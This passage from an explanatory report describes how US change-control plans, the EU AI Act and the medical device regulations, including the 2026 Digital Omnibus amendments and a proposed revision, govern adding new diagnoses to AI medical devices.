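A plan of this kind suits a disease that the manufacturer can name in advance. The maker of a skin classifier might propose to add Behçet's disease once it has a certain number of cases, and specify the accuracy that the new version must reach on this disease and maintain on the old ones. Nobody could have written such a plan for COVID-19 in early 2019. Adding a diagnosis may also change the device's intended use, which would probably require a new application. Changes to the detector that triggers referrals should be easier to plan, since they add no diagnosis.

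In the European Union, AI medical devices come under the medical device regulations and the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act has a provision similar to the American plans. If a provider sets out a change at the time of the first assessment, making that change later doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment. A provider can't set out a change for a disease it didn't foresee, so a device's learning to diagnose one would probably count as a substantial modification.

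The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly changed the timetable. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads the political agreement of May 2026 as settling that AI medical devices can fall under the Act's high-risk rules. Mondaq notes that the agreement exempted machinery, but not medical devices, from direct application of the Act. The industry association MedTech Europe reports that the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices are postponed to 2 August 2028. Until then, a manufacturer that wants to add a disease to its AI system mainly has to follow the medical device regulations.

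The high-risk requirements may never apply directly. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed revising the medical device regulations. According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, the revision would move these devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements have no direct effect. The medical device regulations would still govern the update, so a hospital facing a new disease would have to rely on referrals while the manufacturer collected cases, tested the new version and obtained any required approval.
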